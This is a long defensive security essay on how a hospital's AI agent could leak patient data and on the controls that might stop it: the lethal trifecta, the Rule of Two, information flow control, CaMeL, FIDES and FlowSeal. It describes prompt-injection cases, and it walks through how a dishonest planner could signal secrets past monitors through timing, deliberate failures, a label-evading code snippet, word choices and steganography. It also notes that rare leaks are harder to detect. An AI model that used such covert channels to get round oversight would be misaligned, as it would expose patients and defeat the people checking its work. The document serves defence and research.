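Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", set out a widely cited rule for agents with access to private data in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, and he advised users to avoid the combination entirely. He argued that models cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading, and that the ways a tool could send data out are "almost limitless".

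Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously without supervision, either through human approval or another reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the words "change state" because the trifecta covers only data theft, and planted instructions can also make an agent do other damage.

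The hospital's agent has all three properties: it reads documents that patients upload (A), opens their records (B) and sends letters (C). In one example, Meta treats an email assistant as having only A and B if it can write only to trusted recipients, or if a person checks each draft. By that reading, recipient binding brings the hospital's agent within the rule.

Both rules assume that the danger comes from an outsider who plants an instruction, but an agent may try to leak data without being instructed to.

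| What the hospital removes | Against an outsider's planted instruction | Against an agent that wants to leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | Stops the attack | Does not stop the leak |
| Private data | Leaves nothing to steal | Leaves nothing to leak, but the agent cannot do its job |
| Outside communication | Blocks the theft | Blocks the leak, as long as no exit remains |

Removing untrusted input could take away an opportunity to leak data, such as the email from a supposed rival in Anthropic's 2025 espionage experiment, but genuine patient records may still give the agent a motive.

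An agent can therefore satisfy the Rule of Two and still be dangerous. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can read and change production systems with little human intervention. Meta makes it comply by filtering what it reads by author. This filter does not help if the agent itself is hostile, because the agent still has the data and a way to send it. A hostile agent can safely have access to private data or the ability to communicate externally, but not both.

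Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose its connection before opening internal systems. This also works against a hostile agent, as long as the enforcer makes the switch and the agent cannot reverse it, because the agent never has private data while it can communicate. This would be awkward for referrals, because the agent often won't know what to look up until it has read the record.

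Willison (2026) argues that outside communication is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful. He praises Lockdown Mode for restricting it with fixed rules rather than an AI's judgement, which a clever attack might subvert. This advice was also about prompt injection, but it applies to a hostile agent better than any advice about filtering inputs.

An internal exercise at Anthropic gives some support for limiting where an agent can send data. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the leak,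 such as blocking the transmission whatever its purpose and keeping the credentials out of reach. Claude was following instructions in this exercise rather than pursuing an aim of its own, but a network block works the same way in either case.

Fixed rules can still contain mistakes. Willison had been impressed by the protections against leaks in Claude's web-fetching tool, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a vulnerability in it. At Anthropic, widely used isolation software held up, but a proxy the company had built itself failed. The hospital should therefore use established components where it can, and do its heaviest testing on whatever it builds itself.

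### People who read the agent's work

A firewall cannot stop a person from passing on what the agent has shown or told them, as Jenny did in the simulation with Atlas.

An agent can also get an employee to expose a secret without revealing it to her, by giving her bad advice. At Meta, an engineer acted on an agent's poor advice, apparently believing that another engineer had written it. Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks* reports that this made company and user data available to unauthorised employees for two hours. Meta found that nobody had improperly accessed the data. This was an accident, but a hostile agent could give such advice deliberately, and the employee would then expose the data with her own valid login.

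The hospital can make this harder by limiting contact between the agent and staff. Billing clerks need to see the claim form but not the letter. If the agent needs help, it can choose from a short list of problems, such as a missing diagnosis code, and the software can send the case to whoever is on duty. The agent then cannot pick a sympathetic employee or start a conversation. The software should also label everything the agent writes, so that nobody mistakes it for a colleague's advice.

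These limits make the agent less helpful. A clerk can't ask why it chose a certain code, and has to look at the record herself or ask the doctor. The limits also conflict somewhat with giving the agent a way to raise concerns, because someone has to read what it writes. Sending all such concerns to one privacy officer means only one person reads them, but the agent could still persuade that person.

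### What a second person's approval can do

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no one person can complete it. The hospital could require one employee to request a change to the directory and another to approve it. This would help in a case like Atlas's, because the agent would have to persuade two people, and the second may never have spoken to it. Separation of duties does not stop an employee from leaking information outside the hospital's systems, for instance by photographing a screen.

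Approving every document is much less practical. The agent writes 60,000 words of letters a day, which would take one person four hours to read at 250 words a minute, and longer to check against the records. If 20 referring doctors each read their own ten letters, each would spend 12 minutes. They are also the most likely to notice a fact that the specialist does not need.

People tend to check requests less carefully as the number grows. Anthropic found this among users of Claude Code, who approved about 93% of its permission requests. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic responded by putting the agent in a sandbox where it could work freely, which reduced the number of requests by 84%. The hospital can also reduce requests by leaving routine letters to the enforcer and the referring doctor, and asking for a second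 person's approval only for exceptions, such as a new recipient or a second letter.

For those exceptions, the enforcer should show the approver the actual document, the patient concerned and the destination, not the agent's summary of them. The agent should not choose who approves the request or when, since it could wait until the end of a long shift, when the approver is likely to be tired.

Even a careful approver will miss a message hidden in ordinary wording. OpenAI points out that an agent that needs approval to send a message may already have read sensitive records, and can still disclose them by another permitted route. The approver, like the privacy officer, must also be entitled to see the records.

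Meta hopes that other AI agents can eventually do some of this supervision, because human approval is disruptive or ineffective for work that runs in the background. A second copy of the hospital's agent would be a poor supervisor, because it may act on the same plan as the first.

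## Tracking sensitive data through the agent's work

Recipient binding controls who gets each document, but not what the agent may put in it. The hospital may want a knee surgeon to see a patient's medicines but not the psychiatrist's notes, and the insurer to see neither. Information flow control enforces these limits by attaching labels to data and blocking any flow the labels don't allow. A label stays with the data as the agent copies, combines and summarises it, unlike a permission to open a record.

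### Labels and how they combine

The simplest scheme has two labels, secret and public. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a security model for the US military that included a rule against "writing down", which bars a program that has read secret data from writing to a place with a lower label. The rule stops a program from copying secret files to a public folder whether the cause is a bug or sabotage, even if the program is running under an honest clerk's login.

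In 1976 Dorothy Denning generalised such levels into a lattice, in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Anything made from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that suits a hospital, in which each label lists the people who may read the data. The join of two labels then keeps only the readers on both lists.

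| Data | Who may read it |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosis at this visit | Referring doctor, surgeon, insurer |
| Medicines | Referring doctor, surgeon |
| Psychiatrist's notes | Referring doctor |
| Text based on the diagnosis and medicines | Referring doctor, surgeon |
| Text based on all three | Referring doctor |

If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of permitted readers for two pieces of data, only readers in R₁ ∩ R₂ may see anything derived from both. The policy enforcer allows a message only if every recipient is in that set. Combining data never adds a reader and may remove some. For example, a summary of all 200 cases from one day could not be sent to any outside specialist, because no specialist may read about every patient.

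Labels can also record how much the hospital trusts a piece of data. *SPA* (2026) pairs the Bell–LaPadula rule with one from Kenneth Biba, under which untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted input. A document that a patient uploads would be untrusted, and so would anything the agent derives from it. Most agent systems that use labels were built mainly to track trust, because their designers were worried about prompt injection.

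Someone has to assign the first labels. The hospital can label coded fields by type, but a free-text note gets a single label, which should be strict enough for the most sensitive thing in it.

### Noninterference and the referral letter

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the classic definition of a system that leaks nothing in 1982. Under noninterference, changing the secret must not change what outsiders see. Let P be a program, x its public input, and O the part of its behaviour that an outsider can observe. Then for any two secrets s and s′,

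O(P(x, s)) = O(P(x, s′)).

An AI model's output is partly random, so the definition has to compare the probabilities of outputs rather than single outputs. Garby and Gordon use a version that does this and also allows differences in whether the program finishes.

Noninterference is much stricter than a ban on copying. A program that sends "OK" when a patient has HIV, and nothing otherwise, violates noninterference even though it copies no words from the record.

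Any useful referral letter violates noninterference, the rule that sensitive data must not affect what an outside observer sees, because a letter that reports a penicillin allergy has to differ from one for a patient without it. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) describes noninterference as widely recognised to be too strict for real applications.

The hospital therefore needs declassification, an authorised decision to release information derived from labelled data. It can make that decision in advance, by listing the surgeon as someone allowed to read the patient's list of medicines, or when the letter is ready to send. In both cases, how well the labels protect the patient depends on how well someone chose what to release.

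*Agent libOS* (2026) draws on earlier work that sorts release rules by what they release, who may release it, where and when. For the letter, a rule could let the referring doctor release the history they selected, only through the hospital's outbox and only once after the visit. *Agent libOS* ties each release to one recipient and one exact text, so an agent cannot get approval for a harmless letter and then send a different one. It does not control what the recipient does with the letter.

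Noninterference is still a useful standard for everything the hospital has not released. For example, a change in the psychiatrist's notes should not change the letter to the knee surgeon.

### Once the model has read a secret

In ordinary software, a label can follow each variable through the program. Data is harder to track through a model because the model processes its whole context as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text), and any word it writes may depend on anything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of that stream to label separately as an open challenge.

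The cautious solution is to give every response the join of all the labels in the context. Suppose the hospital's agent reads the psychiatrist's notes before it fills in the claim form. Only the referring doctor may read those notes, so only that doctor may read the form, and the enforcer blocks the form even if the agent did not use the notes. The same happens to the letter and every later document until someone clears the context.

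Costa and colleagues measured how much of an agent's work this prevents, using AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which some incoming data contains planted instructions. With no attack under way, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without these controls, and 37.5% when the researchers added labels and checked every tool call against them.

Some researchers have tried to track influence more finely. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that shaped a response, then regenerates it from those messages alone. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each token in the context influenced a proposed action and shows the most influential passages to another model, which allows or denies the action.

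If the agent is hostile, regenerating the response is probably safer than relying on an influence estimate. The new response cannot quote a message that the model no longer has, though the choice of which messages to keep could still reveal something. An influence estimate may fail to detect that a single word, chosen to signal a diagnosis, depends on that diagnosis.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

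Another approach is to keep secrets away from the model that decides what to do. Simon Willison proposed a design in 2023 with two models. A planner has tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in 2025. Going by the description from Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle one of the hospital's cases like this:

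1. The planner receives the request for a claim form and a letter, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the record and tags each value with its source and permitted readers.
3. The program passes the relevant values to the quarantined model, which drafts the letter.
4. The interpreter stores the draft as a variable that inherits the tags of everything used to write it. The planner never reads the draft.
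5. Before each send, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a small function that looks at the recipient, the content and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The planner fixed the steps before any model read the patient's uploaded document, so an instruction hidden in the document cannot add a step that emails the record elsewhere. It can still corrupt the wording of the letter.

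#### What the design costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests showed larger drops in performance. When Garby and Gordon reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of them with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the checks on.

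The planning step itself also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any policies on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner had to settle on a plan before seeing the data. At the hospital, a plan written for one insurer would fail if the record listed two.

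Part of the loss comes from tasks that the defence is right to block. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and carry out the payment described in it, which a careful policy should refuse. Garby and Gordon cite *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which describes a related system whose policies cut completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. That paper notes that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". The hospital should lose less because its two tasks need only a few kinds of flow, which staff can approve in advance.

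### FIDES: hiding only what is restricted

Costa and colleagues' own system, Microsoft's FIDES, lets the planner see some results as it goes, so that it can adapt:

1. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
3. If the hidden data needs summarising, the planner sends it to an isolated model that has no tools. The summary goes into a new variable.
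4. If the planner needs a fact to choose its next step, it can ask the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and read the answer.
5. Before each tool call, a policy engine can check that no untrusted data influenced the decision to act, and that every recipient may read what the call sends.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

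| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding data recovers some of the lost ability to complete tasks. A stronger model recovers more. With OpenAI's o1 and the checks off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent.

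These results are weaker evidence about confidentiality than about injection. In the tests, FIDES hid data from the planner only when the data was untrusted, and never because it was confidential.

FIDES also enforces a narrower guarantee than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. It blocks direct flows of secret data into places an outsider can see, but it doesn't stop an outsider from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference because it would in effect ban any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

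The yes-or-no answers are a reasonable exception when the danger is a planted instruction, since an instruction can't fit into one bit. They are less safe when the danger is a leaked secret because, as Schroeder de Witt argues, one bit can reveal a diagnosis.

### Taking the release decision away from the agent

Many privacy defences rely on the agent's own model to decide whether a disclosure is appropriate. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary requests easily defeat this. It tested detailed instructions that required the agent to get consent before answering any request for information. When the attacker shared a page with a blank section for the agent to fill in, the agent treated this as joint work rather than a request and disclosed 52.2% of the sensitive items.

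In another attack, the attacker listed true and false statements about a person and asked the agent to delete the false ones. The agent wrote nothing sensitive, but the statements it left in place confirmed 75.6% of the items.

Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, uses software that intercepts every tool call and tracks which protected records the agent has read. It lets messages through to trusted recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For any other recipient, it sends the relevant records and the proposed message to a separate model call, which receives none of the conversation and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Leakage fell to 0.5% for the shared page and 2.3% for the deletion trick. The agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

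FlowSeal did much worse when disclosure was the right outcome. In a test where the person concerned would consent if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the authorised information, while the four other defences delivered between 61% and 86%. The agent often failed to ask for consent. The hospital's referral letters are authorised disclosures, and at that rate only about 65 of the day's 200 would go out. The hospital could avoid much of this shortfall by building the doctor's approval into every case instead of waiting for the agent to request it.

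A model also still makes the final judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that approved everything, leakage on the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. When they used a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed no tasks.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) places the model entirely outside the trusted part of the system. When the labels forbid a call, an approved authority can permit that exact call and nothing else. The authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another model.

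Kravchenko and colleagues' system also works out what label a call will produce before the call runs. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as one in their tests that opened a confidential ledger and emailed it. Checking only the agent's label beforehand would have let the email go, because the context did not yet contain anything secret. They reported no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with between 64.2% and 91% of the useful work done. They state that their guarantee concerns authorised and recorded releases, and is not noninterference.

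### The 2026 extensions of CaMeL

Fixed plans work poorly for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because these agents have to react to whatever appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the fixed-plan design to them and kept up to 57% of the performance of the larger commercial models. A hostile page could still give the quarantined model false information to push the program down a branch the attacker preferred, which the paper calls branch steering.

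CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before anything runs. It can therefore enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a drastic action, which CaMeL does not naturally express because it checks each call separately. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not enforce, so the result shows that CaMeLoT adds a capability, not that it should replace CaMeL. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools that act on the outside world, but it relies on CaMeL's run-time checks to control who may read the data.

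Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent in a team separately is not enough. In their demonstration, a database contained a planted instruction. The agent that read the instruction and the agent coordinating the work both treated it as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the text in its request to a third agent, which took the request as a trusted instruction and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

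Across five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark is little help in measuring how much protection either setup adds for the strongest models.

CaMeL lacked a proof of noninterference, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) listed as future work. Garby and Gordon gave computer-checked proofs of noninterference for their own system. Using GPT-5.2 with enforcement always on, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

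### When the planner is dishonest

Nearly all these tests assume that the model is trying to do its job and that the danger comes from outside. Costa and colleagues list the model as a trusted part of the system, and Shim and colleagues assume an agent that would never leak intentionally. Suppose instead that the hospital runs a design like CaMeL, and that its planner is trying to let the insurer know which patients have seen a psychiatrist. The quarantined model is another copy of the same model and has the same aim.

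The planner has not seen the record, so it has nothing to leak yet. But it writes the program that will handle the record, and it could try the following:

1. **Send the notes directly.** The program emails the psychiatrist's notes to the insurer. The enforcer finds that the insurer is not a permitted reader and refuses. The planner's reason for trying makes no difference.
2. **Put the notes in the claim form.** The program copies them into a comment field. The text keeps its label, so the enforcer refuses this too.
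3. **Signal by timing.** The program submits the claim before drafting the letter if the patient has seen a psychiatrist, and afterwards if not. Both claims are identical and go to the right insurer, but the arrival time carries one bit.
4. **Signal by failing.** For patients who have seen a psychiatrist, the program attempts a forbidden send. The enforcer blocks it and the case stops, so the claim arrives late. The block itself has become the message.
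5. **Use the letter.** If the intended reader is someone at the surgeon's clinic, the program asks the quarantined model to open with one greeting for patients who have seen a psychiatrist and another for everyone else. The letter's label now reflects the notes, but the doctor who approves its release sees only a polite greeting.

CaMeL does catch the simplest version of the timing signal, because it treats an action inside a secret condition as secret. Garby and Gordon found a way round this, adapted here to the hospital:

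```
a = True
b = True
if seen_psychiatrist: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: submit_claim_now()
```

If the patient has seen a psychiatrist, the third line makes `a` false and labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `b` stays true and keeps its public label, and the claim goes out at once. If the patient has not seen one, `b` becomes false and the claim waits. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, so it misses what the program reveals by leaving `b` unchanged.

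Garby and Gordon also found that CaMeL reruns failed plans outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so each refusal can leak one bit and repeated attempts can leak a whole secret. An outsider would have to trick the planner into writing code that exploits this, but a dishonest planner can just write it.

#### What still holds

| Protection | Honest planner, hostile data | Dishonest planner |
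| --- | --- | --- |
| Each document goes only to its bound recipient | Holds | Holds |
| Labelled data does not go directly to someone who may not read it | Holds | Holds, if the model cannot change labels or policies |
| Planted text cannot add steps to the plan | Holds | Gives no protection, since the planner can add the steps itself |
| The choice, order and timing of actions reveal nothing | Only partly covered | The planner can use them as signals |
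| An approved letter contains only what the approver meant to release | Depends on the approver | The planner can write for the approver's blind spots |

The checks on recipients still work when the model is malicious, because they compare a label with an address and the model supplies neither. Garby and Gordon's theorem gives the strongest form of this protection. It treats the model as an arbitrary source of text, so it holds whatever the model writes. Even a planner that relabels untrusted data as trusted cannot use that to leak secrets. The theorem assumes that the hospital has labelled its data correctly and placed a check at every exit. It also does not cover whether a program finishes, so it would not stop the planner from leaking information by making a program fail.

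A dishonest agent weakens declassification most. Costa and colleagues point out that a system may allow a release that breaks the confidentiality rule if no untrusted data influenced the decision, because such a release can be assumed to be intentional. But a dishonest planner may well intend the leak itself. FlowSeal's checker has a similar weakness. Shim and colleagues found that it fails mainly on rephrased information, and a hostile agent can rephrase as much as it likes. Tying approval to one exact text stops the agent from swapping in a different letter after approval, but does not help an approver who cannot see a signal hidden in the text.

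#### Removing the planner

The hospital can remove most of these choices because its work is regular. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. The hospital's cases nearly fit, since each involves opening the record, filling in the form, drafting the letter and sending both. A programmer can write that sequence once, so the hospital needs no planner. The quarantined model would draft the letter from the fields that the surgeon may read and the history that the doctor selected. Unless the doctor had included the psychiatrist's notes, the model would not see them and could not signal their contents.

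This makes the system less flexible. It would send any case the programmer did not foresee, such as a patient with two insurers, to the billing office. An organisation with more varied work would still need a planner, but it could forbid plans that branch on patient data and use a tool like CaMeLoT to check the order of steps before they run.

In the hospital's version, the model no longer chooses any action or recipient. It still writes the 300 words of the letter, and it can use them to leak any information it was given for writing the letter to the wrong person at the surgeon's clinic.

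## Hidden messages in permitted outputs

A letter can go to the right surgeon, with the referring doctor's approval, and still carry a message that the doctor did not notice. Hiding the existence of a message, and not only its content as encryption does, is called steganography. The hospital can't count on detecting hidden messages, but it can estimate how much information they could carry and redesign the agent's outputs to reduce that amount.

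### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons posed the classic version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything in them, so they must hide the plan in messages that look innocent. In the hospital example, the agent is one prisoner, a clerk at the surgeon's clinic might be the other, and the hospital is the warden.

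The idea came from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The system's messages needed digital signatures so that the Soviet Union could be sure they were genuine, but the signatures turned out to have room for a hidden message. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.

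An inspector who reads every message can still miss hidden information. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a case in which each message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. An inspector who decrypts either form finds the expected text, but a receiver who can tell the forms apart learns one extra bit from the sender's choice. Similarly, if two billing codes are both correct for the same treatment, an agent can signal one bit by choosing between them, and an auditor who checks the claim against the record will approve either code.

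### When inspecting the output cannot help

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, the full version of a 1998 paper, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees an output and must decide whether it came from an honest sender or from one who is hiding something. Let P_C be the probability distribution of ordinary outputs and P_S the distribution of outputs that carry a message. The relative entropy, or divergence, between them is

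D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) × log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum covers every possible output x. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls the hiding method perfectly secure in that case. Any given letter is then just as likely to come from an honest agent as from one that is leaking, so someone who sees only the letter can do no better than guess. Cachin also points out that processing an output cannot increase the divergence. A scanner that turns each letter into a risk score therefore can't find a difference that the letters themselves lack.

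If the hiding is imperfect, the warden has a chance of detecting it. Cachin shows that if the divergence is ε and the warden must never accuse an honest sender, the warden will miss a message-carrying output with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). At ε = 0.01, that probability is at least 99.3%. But the divergence adds up over independent letters. If the agent hid something in all 200 of a day's letters, the total would be 2, and the minimum chance of missing the leak would fall to 25%. After ten days, it would be about one in a million.

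These figures describe the best possible test, which requires exact knowledge of both distributions, so a real hospital would do worse. Still, they suggest that an agent with an imperfect method is much less likely to be detected if it leaks rarely than if it leaks in every letter.

### What the sender needs

Perfect hiding depends on three conditions, and the hospital can interfere with each of them to some extent.

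A hidden message works only if a receiver sees the output and knows that it may contain one. Binding each document to one recipient reduces the number of possible receivers, but the insurer and the specialist's clinic are still among them.

The sender and receiver also need a shared key or convention. Cachin assumes that the warden knows everything about the method except a secret key. A copy of the agent with no memory of earlier cases has no obvious place to keep such a key, but training may have put one into the model itself. The two sides also don't always have to agree on a key beforehand. *Public Key Steganography* gives methods for exchanging keys within innocent-looking messages and proves them secure under standard cryptographic assumptions.

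Two copies of one model might settle on the same convention for hiding messages without exchanging anything. This could happen if the insurer processes claims with the same model that the hospital's agent runs on. Such a convention is weaker than a secret key, because the hospital also has a copy of the model and might use it to work out the convention.

The remaining condition is a good model of normal output. Random bits can perfectly conceal an encrypted message, but Cachin notes that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. A proof of security is therefore only as good as its description of what the warden considers normal. In the hospital, what is normal depends on the patient. A paragraph about kidney function is ordinary in one referral and strange in another, so a letter carrying a hidden message has to look normal for that patient's record.

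### Why language models matter

For ordinary prose, the last condition was long the hardest to meet. Older formal theories required the sender to know exactly how plausible any possible text was, which *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) calls unrealistic. A language model gives a usable approximation because it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The sender's task is even easier in the hospital's case because the model writes all the letters. Its own probabilities define what a normal letter looks like, so it does not need to imitate a human writer.

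Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, studied how to hide a message, encrypted to look like random bits, in ordinary text. They proved that a method is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message and the text. A coupling is a joint probability distribution that links two quantities without changing the distribution of either one.

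The same framework shows how much can get through. If X is the encrypted message, S is the text that carries it and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, then the text reveals

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

bits about the message. Perfect security fixes the first two terms, because X must look random and S must look like ordinary text. The most information therefore gets through when the joint entropy H(X, S) is as small as possible, hence "minimum entropy coupling".

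The researchers tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and with audio and image models. The divergence from normal output was about as small as the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods produced divergences many orders of magnitude larger. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method makes some transmission errors and needs too much computation to work well with a language model's full vocabulary.

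The proof applies most directly to a dishonest supplier of the software that runs the model, and less directly to a model hiding a message by itself. In the 2022 experiments, the sender controls the random draw that picks each token from the model's probabilities. In the hospital, the software makes that draw, so the model would have to alter its own probabilities to hide a message.

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes training a model to hide messages in its text. A classifier that used features of the text scored 0.62 at distinguishing text with hidden messages from normal output, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the model's full output probabilities scored 1.00. A hospital that runs its own model can record those probabilities, so it has more evidence for detecting hidden messages than one that receives only text. But it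 would have no known examples of its own agent's hidden messages to train a classifier on.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that general-purpose models had a limited and uneven ability to hide messages. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that they could not get short messages past a monitor without extra help, but in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* most messages went undetected and accuracy reached 65%. Models secretly trained to leak did better. In work by Meier, Wahle and colleagues, included in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), they delivered 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy. The hospital should not base its defences on the weaker results, because models have improved since and it may not learn of the next improvement in time.

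### Capacity is the freedom left in the task

An agent can hide a message in an output through any choice the task leaves open. If N versions of the output are equally acceptable, the agent can encode up to log₂ N bits by choosing among them, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Suppose, for illustration, that the claim form has three places where either of two entries would be correct. That gives eight acceptable versions of the form, so the agent's choice among them can carry 3 bits. Suppose also that the agent has, on average, one choice between two equally good options for each word of the letter.

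| Output | Per case | Per day | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim form | 3 bits | 600 bits | 150,000 bits |
| Referral letter | 300 bits | 60,000 bits | 15 million bits |

One bit per word is a reasonable assumption. The specially trained model in *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* hid about 1.8 bits per token, though with some errors, and a token is usually shorter than a word.

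How serious these amounts are depends on the secret.

| Secret | Size | What could carry it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether one patient has a certain disease | 1 bit | One form, with two bits to spare |
| Which of the 400,000 patients is meant | 19 bits | Seven forms, or 19 words of a letter |
| A nine-digit identity number | 30 bits | Ten forms, or 30 words of a letter |
| Whether each of 400,000 patients has the disease | 400,000 bits | 667 working days of forms, or 7 of letters |
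| All the records, at 10,000 characters each | 32 billion bits | More than 2,000 years of letters |

The last row assumes eight bits per character. Compression would make the leak several times faster, but it would still take centuries. Hidden messages are therefore better suited to leaking a few facts than to stealing the whole database. The leak in the fourth row would also require the agent to have read every record, which would take years with case-by-case access.

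A single diagnosis is even easier to leak than the table indicates, because the claim form already names the patient and the agent does not need 19 bits to identify them. With just one free choice on each form, an agent can tell an insurance clerk which patients have seen a psychiatrist.

The hidden bits are divided among the recipients. If the hospital's claims went to 20 insurers in equal numbers, each insurer would see only 30 of the day's 600 bits. That is enough for one identity number, or for a yes-or-no fact about each of ten patients with room left over.

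#### Acceptable versions are not always equally common

The figure of 3 bits is a ceiling on what eight acceptable forms can carry, and an agent that wants to avoid detection may have to settle for less. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for a broad class of sources, a perfectly secure method can approach the Shannon entropy of the normal output but not exceed it. This entropy is

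H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is how often version x normally appears. If all eight versions are equally common, H is 3 bits. But suppose honest agents use one version 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. H is then about 0.56 bits, or 112 bits a day. An agent that sent more than this would have to use the rare versions too often, and the hospital could in principle notice. The hospital therefore gains something from consistent habits even where it has no strict rule.

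#### Order, timing and failure

If one agent chose the order in which to submit the day's 200 claims, it could encode about 1,245 bits in that order (log₂ 200!), twice what the forms themselves could carry. With a separate copy of the agent for each claim, no single copy chooses the order, but each could still send a signal by finishing early or late.

Deliberate failures carry much less information. If 1% of cases normally fail, the agent could use failures to send about 0.08 bits per case, or 16 bits a day, without changing the failure rate. It could send more by failing more often, but the billing office would notice the extra unfinished claims.

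### The Orange Book's limits

The Orange Book, the US government's criteria for judging secure computer systems, set numerical guidelines for hidden channels. The criteria first appeared in 1983 and became a Department of Defense standard in 1985 (Gligor, 1993, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*). A rate above 100 bits per second counted as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A rate below one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. The criteria also recommended that a system be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

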